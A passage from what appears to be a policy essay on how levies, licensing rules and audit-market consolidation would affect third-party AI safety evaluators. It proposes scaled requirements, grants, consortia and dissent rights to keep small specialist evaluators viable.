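Cost is probably the weakest objection to a levy. Anthropic plans to spend at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation, which is more than 60 times the combined value of the six British contracts for chemical and biological testing. Experts are much scarcer than money, and a law that suddenly required every large developer to be assessed twice a year could lead to many rushed assessments.

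The rules could also speed up consolidation. Latham & Watkins warns that few firms will meet Illinois's requirements in the short term, because traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and researchers in that field may lack experience of formal audits. An audit firm can gain the expertise by buying a team of researchers. The Illinois law makes that easy, since a firm can show its competence through its experience of "employing or contracting with" technical experts. Security checks, insurance and paperwork also cost a ten-person evaluator far more per head than Deloitte.

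DeFond and Lennox (2011) found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The firms that left were generally worse than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter auditors, so audits improved as the number of firms fell. Rules that push out small AI evaluators may not have the same effect, because a small biological evaluator could be excellent at virology and still lack a compliance department.

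Kalkar and colleagues suggest several ways to keep small evaluators in the market. Requirements would depend on an organisation's size, so a small one might need written procedures and conflict-of-interest declarations but not a compliance team. Each licence would cover a specific kind of work, and the fund would offer grants to new evaluators. Specialists could also work as subcontractors or in a consortium, with one lead organisation accountable for the result.

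Under that last arrangement, SecureBio could supply virologists to a larger firm without selling itself. But if the lead firm also controlled the report, its managers could soften the virologists' findings, as an owner could. To prevent this, the licence would need to give the specialists a right to publish a dissent.
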